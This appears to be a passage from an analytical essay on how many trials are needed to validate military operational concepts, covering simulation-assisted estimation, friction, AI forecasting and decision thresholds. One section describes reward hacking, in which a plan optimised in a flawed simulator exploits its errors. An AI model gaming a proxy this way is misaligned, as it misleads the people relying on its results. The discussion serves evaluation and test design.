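| A 90% win rate differs from 50% | 20 for each concept |
| A 70% win rate differs from 50% | 93 for each concept |
| A 60% win rate differs from 50% | 388 for each concept |

Rejecting a bad concept takes far fewer trials than confirming a good one. A concept that succeeds 90 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of failing three or more of its first five trials. An army that sees three failures in the first five trials can therefore drop the claim of 90 percent reliability.

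Drone tactics can be tested often enough to reach even the largest of these numbers. If 50 crews each fly four missions a day, testing two tactics 388 times each takes four days. But an army that held ten brigade exercises a year would need almost three years for 29 trials and nearly 80 years for the same comparison. A campaign happens only once, and by the same arithmetic, one success supports 95 percent confidence only that the chance of success was at least 5 percent.

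Air combat lies in between. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, describes two American tests over Nevada in the late 1970s, in which F-15s and F-14s fought smaller jets that stood in for Soviet MiG-21s. The first test, AIMVAL, compared missile designs and called for 540 valid engagements. The second, ACEVAL, examined how outcomes changed with the number of aircraft on each side. It called for 360 engagements, which took 1,488 sorties. ACEVAL covered seven force ratios and three levels of help from ground controllers, so an even spread would give about 17 engagements for each combination, slightly too few to tell a 90 percent win rate from a 50 percent one.

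The formulas also assume that $p$ stays the same throughout the trials. One of the analysts in Nevada noted that small hardware advantages in AIMVAL tended to disappear as opponents adapted. When that happens, $p$ changes during the trials, and running more of them gives a more precise estimate only of its average.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed, even if nobody trusts the simulator's scores. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. Testers repeat each real trial in simulation under the same conditions to get pairs of results. They also run the simulator on many other conditions drawn from the same range.

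Suppose a concept wins 60 percent of 50 real trials. It wins 80 percent of simulated versions of the same trials, but only 72 percent of 10,000 simulated trials. The 50 conditions were evidently about 8 points easier than average, so a better estimate of the real win rate is 52 percent. The simulator's general tendency to overstate the win rate cancels out because the correction uses only the difference between the two simulated win rates.

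In symbols, let $F_i$ be the result of real trial $i$, $G_i$ its simulated partner and $G'_j$ the results of $k$ extra simulated trials. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight the simulator gets (it was 1 in the example). Luo and colleagues proved that with the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of this estimate is

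$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between paired real and simulated results. If extra simulated trials are practically free, $k/(k+n)$ approaches 1, and the real trials required fall to a fraction $1-r^2$ of the original number.

| Correlation $r$ | Fraction of real trials still needed | In place of 388 |
|---|---|---|
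| 0.5 | 75% | 291 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 198 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 74 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 8 |

The savings are small until the correlation is very high, and in practice they can be smaller than the formula predicts. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used paired trials to measure how well a robot arm picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With a correlation of 0.72, they saved a little over 25 percent of the real trials, compared with the 52 percent possible under the formula. With a correlation of 0.59, they saved just over 20 percent, compared with a possible 35 percent. The shortfall is partly because their method gives a guarantee that holds even for small samples, which requires extra trials.

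They also found a case where simulation didn't reduce the amount of real-world testing needed. The correlation of 0.59 came from tests with four starting positions for the object, one of which was harder than the others. When they dropped the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. A combat model might similarly separate hopeless plans from feasible ones without helping anyone choose among the feasible ones.

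The highest correlations from robot experiments, some above 0.98, do not belong in the table above because they compare the average scores of several policies. The $r$ in the formula compares individual trials of a single concept, and chance alone can keep it low. Suppose a concept has an 80 percent chance of success in half of all battles and a 40 percent chance in the other half. A perfect simulator would give exactly those chances, but its correlation with actual wins and losses would be only 0.41, which saves 17 percent of the real trials. Testers could skip the trials if they already knew the simulator was perfect, but they need the trials to find that out.

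Testers also have to measure $r$. If the results follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.99 in eight paired trials is compatible with a true value from about 0.94 to 0.998. If the true value is 0.94, they would need 45 real trials instead of eight.

### When optimisation breaks the correlation

A correlation measured on ordinary strategies may not hold for a strategy an AI system found by searching in the simulator. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. A stand-in for the real goal must correlate with that goal under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the stand-in does worse at the real goal than the base policy does. The definition does not limit how far the stand-in and the real goal can diverge in situations the base policy never reaches.

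The reduction in trials can disappear, as in the earlier example of a simulator that wrongly lets trucks cross a swamp. The results of simulated and real attacks might correlate at 0.9 on ordinary routes. But the optimised plan sends every truck through the swamp, and the simulator predicts success every time. Because its predictions no longer vary, they can't account for differences between real attacks, and the army needs all 388 trials again. If the staff had relied on the old correlation and planned for 74 trials, their test would have only a 23 percent chance of detecting a real ten-point improvement.

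As long as paired trials use the optimised concept itself, their estimate stays right on average, however badly the search has exploited the simulator. The army loses the saving in trials, and the margin of error is more than twice as wide as planned, but the wider margin is at least a visible warning. It is dangerous to validate the simulator on last year's concepts and then accept its results for a new one.

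Luo and colleagues also caution that validating a system requires more than measuring an average, and that testers must separately look for rare disasters and known ways to fail. If a concept wins 60 percent of the time but loses an entire army in 1 percent of cases, a test of 74 trials has a 48 percent chance of including no such disaster, and testers could not detect the danger from the average.

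### The case that feedback is a bottleneck

Real-world testing hardly limits progress in mathematics. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and the system can try again immediately if one fails. People still have to check that the theorem states what they intended, but nobody has to run an experiment, and no opponent can change the rules of arithmetic. A combat simulator can also check a concept automatically, but only against the rules programmed into it.

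The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that most of the world is not like mathematics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on work with Sayash Kapoor, he describes a big gap between AI models and useful products, and warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organisations. He says this limits how fast they can learn, because the data take time to arrive and people don't want a system to make its mistakes on them.

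Narayanan was mainly discussing applications such as self-driving cars and shopping agents, but his argument seems stronger for war. An army at peace has no real battles to learn from, while a travel company can already let an AI agent book real trips. He also separates the difficulty of collecting data from the harm errors cause, and both are extreme in a military campaign.

Watts gives a reason to expect that faster computers won't remove the problem. He traces friction to the limits of human minds and bodies, to information that is scattered or out of reach, and to nonlinearity, in which small differences can have very large effects. One of his examples is the equation

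$$x_{n+1} = k\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

With $k=4$, a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step on average. An error of one part in a million grows to cover the whole range in about 20 steps, and measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately adds only ten more. Extra computing power doesn't help much when the limit is the accuracy of that measurement.

This rules out predicting the course of a particular battle in detail, but not estimating how often a concept wins. Averages can be stable even when single runs are not, and Watts himself accepts that a theory of war could predict general patterns.

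However, Watts also reports that F-15s with a data link showing pilots where everyone was, and whom their colleagues were targeting, beat similar fighters without it by four to one or better. He concludes that the difference in friction between the two sides matters more than the total. A new concept can therefore win without eliminating friction, and trials can reveal a large advantage like this fairly quickly. Watts expects the advantage to shrink once the enemy has the same equipment. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, similarly finds that new technologies appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others.

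Secret enemy capabilities are a harder obstacle because running more trials doesn't reveal them. An army could succeed in 299 trials against the jammer it believes the enemy has and still not know whether it would succeed against one the enemy has kept switched off.

Trials can also reveal the concept to the enemy. If each trial has a 2 percent chance of doing so, 29 trials have a 44 percent chance, and 299 will almost certainly reveal it. An army that depends on surprise has to choose between knowing that its concept works and keeping it secret. Small indoor tests are less likely to reveal the concept, but they leave out more of the real-world friction.

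### Ways to need fewer large trials

Davis and colleagues proposed splitting an operation into building blocks and testing most of them separately. They divided their example, stopping an invading army within days, into seven operations, including defending against missiles, securing bases, suppressing air defences and striking armoured columns from long range.

The arithmetic is surprisingly favourable. Suppose the operation needs all seven blocks to work, and they fail independently with reliabilities $p_1$ to $p_7$. The reliability of the whole is their product, $P$. If testers try each block 29 times, the chance that no block ever fails is

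$$p_1^{29}\,p_2^{29}\cdots p_7^{29} = P^{29}$$

This is also the chance that the whole operation would succeed 29 times in a row. So 203 small trials without a failure give the same assurance as 29 successful trials of the whole operation, and different units can run the small ones at the same time.

The weak point is the assumption that the blocks are independent. Friction such as fog can disrupt several at once, and testing each one separately will not show the combined effect. Davis and colleagues accept this, and want to keep large field experiments for testing integration and discovering unexpected problems. One experiment they suggest would measure how long a joint headquarters takes to become fully competent at directing long-range fire in a fast-moving battle. Testing the radios, software and staff separately could not measure this, because the delay comes from people learning to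 make them all work together.

Cheap robots make parallel testing possible on a scale that crewed vehicles don't. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has made this official policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War ordered continuous field experiments with AI and feedback "within days not years" (Department of War, 2026). The Swarm Forge project pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting, and Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation and its links with development and operations.

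Parallel trials provide less information than their number suggests if they share the same conditions. Suppose an army flies 300 drone missions in ten batches of 30, and all the missions within a batch face the same weather, jamming and opposing unit. If results within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 missions provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of flights in those ten batches would provide no more information than 50 independent missions. Testing in new places and against new opponents adds more information than flying extra drones, but takes longer to arrange.

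Another approach is to choose a concept that needs less proof. Davis and colleagues argue that high confidence of success under a wide range of assumptions matters more than the cheapest success under the expected ones. Suppose concept A wins 90 percent of the time if the enemy behaves as expected and 20 percent if it doesn't, while concept B wins 70 percent either way. A is better only if the chance of the expected behaviour is above 71 percent, and field trials at home can't establish that. Choosing B removes the need to estimate that chance, but B wins less often than A if the enemy does behave as expected. B's robustness also covers only the surprises that someone thought to include in the analysis.

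An army can also learn during the fight. The memorandum calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which makes the war itself part of the test. For small, repeated actions, this can help long before anyone has proof. If crews fly 20 missions with each of two tactics, and the true success rates are 60 and 50 percent, the better tactic will be ahead about two times in three and behind about one time in five. It therefore makes sense to shift most crews each day to whichever tactic is ahead, long before the 388th flight. An army can't do this with a landing by several divisions, because it can't repeat the landing the next day with a different tactic.

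Cotra challenges the bottleneck more generally by asking what would happen if AI systems transferred skills from games, code and other simulated settings so well that they needed very little real-world practice. She worries that companies might build such a system almost entirely through simulation and internal use, so that outsiders would see little of its ability until its release. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer from games, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his thesis, so new evidence could resolve part of their disagreement.

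Cotra also cares more about the first dangerous use of AI than about when the last cautious industry adopts it. Similarly, slow adoption by most armed forces would be little comfort if one of them found a concept that worked. Better transfer from simulation to reality would help such a force with skills, including adapting quickly when a plan goes wrong, but it would not reveal what the enemy was hiding.

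### Forecasts in place of tests

If AI judgement were good enough, a government might ask for a forecast and skip some of the trials. AI forecasters have improved very fast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

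Four of the ten professionals in the Metaculus results still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 did about 12 points worse than the professionals. A staff that polled hundreds of AI models about a plan could therefore get a worse answer than one that asked a few good models.

Neither Wilson nor the Institute suggests that forecasts could replace military tests, which would be a large step. A typical tournament question is how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. Forecasters can draw on a long record of similar quarters for that, but a new operational concept has no such record. Matching the best human forecasters is also a modest standard for war, since all known casualty forecasts before the Gulf War were too high.

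Even an excellent forecast may not settle whether a concept will work. If a forecaster correctly estimates a 55 percent chance of success, the outcome is still uncertain, and a trial would reduce that uncertainty by producing new evidence.

Forecasts can still reduce the number of real trials needed if testers combine them with real results. The method for correcting simulated results works with any prediction that testers can make before each trial. An AI forecast of whether each river crossing will succeed could replace the simulator's result in the formula. The more closely its forecasts correlated with the real outcomes, the fewer real crossings testers would need. Armed forces could also have AI systems forecast the results of every exercise and component test. Within a few years they would have hundreds of scored military forecasts, which would be much better grounds for trusting the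 next one than a record of forecasting car deliveries.

### Knowing that a concept works and deciding to use it

All these numbers concern what it takes to know that a concept works. A leader may act on much less. Let $G$ be what a leader expects to gain from success and $L$ what failure would cost, both compared with doing nothing. Acting looks worthwhile to that leader if the chance of success satisfies

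$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If an idea's failure would do three times as much harm as its success would do good, it is worth adopting only if its chance of success exceeds 75 percent. For a simple precaution, such as scattering parked vehicles in case a new drone tactic works, failure might do only a tenth as much harm as success would do good, so a chance of about 9 percent is enough. Defenders can often adopt unproven ideas because failure would do comparatively little harm.

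The threshold also falls when doing nothing looks worse. Suppose the leader in the first case becomes convinced that the balance of power is shifting against the country. Success was originally one unit better than doing nothing, and failure was three units worse. If the expected decline makes doing nothing two units worse, success is now three units better than doing nothing and failure is one unit worse. The required chance of success drops from 75 percent to 25 percent, so the leader could attack while believing that the concept would probably fail.

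Nobody can know that a concept works until it has been properly tested, but somebody may try it before then. An inflated simulation score makes a premature attempt more likely. If a simulator gives a concept an 80 percent chance of victory and the true chance is 30 percent, a leader who requires at least 75 percent will attack because of the error.

Armed forces have often accepted concepts before testing them properly, as the US Army did with its tank destroyers, and current American policy favours speed. The Secretary's memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the possible blockers to rapid experimentation and fielding, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. It also calls for more field experiments. The policy covers adopting AI tools, which an army can withdraw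 if they disappoint, and does not extend to starting wars on the basis of simulation results.

The memorandum also requires that the newest AI models reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. If a planning system changes that often, trials of one version may provide little evidence about the next. Luo and colleagues' method partly solves this problem, because it can use results from an earlier version in place of simulated ones. Testers would still need to run some trials of the new version, paired with old ones under the same conditions, to find out how much of the earlier evidence still applies.
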